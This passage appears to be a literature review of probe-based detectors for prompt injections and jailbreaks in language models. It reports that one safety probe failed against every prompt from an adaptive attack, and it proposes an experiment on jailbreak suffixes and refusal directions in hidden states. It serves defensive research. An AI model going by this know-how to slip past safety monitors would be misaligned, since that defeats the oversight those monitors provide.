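Probes that only detect attacks can generalise well. In *BASIS* (2026), probes on Qwen3-8B were trained to recognise one of six types of prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model has to process). They ranked attacks of all six types above clean text without error. But a detector may respond to incidental features of the text. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe for harmful prompts also distinguished two harmless collections of text fairly well. It blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 from an adaptive attack.

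Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, used hidden states to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts in eight models, including base models without safety training, such as GPT-J. In base models, the separation can't depend on a learned refusal, so it may reflect the unusual wording or subject of the prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer where the two groups separate clearly does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

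None of these probe studies tests whether optimised suffixes share features beyond the push away from refusal. The suffixes from Ball, Hasrati and colleagues would be suitable for testing this. An experimenter could average the orthogonal part of the shift over half of the requests, remove this average from the hidden states for the other half, and see how often the model refuses again.
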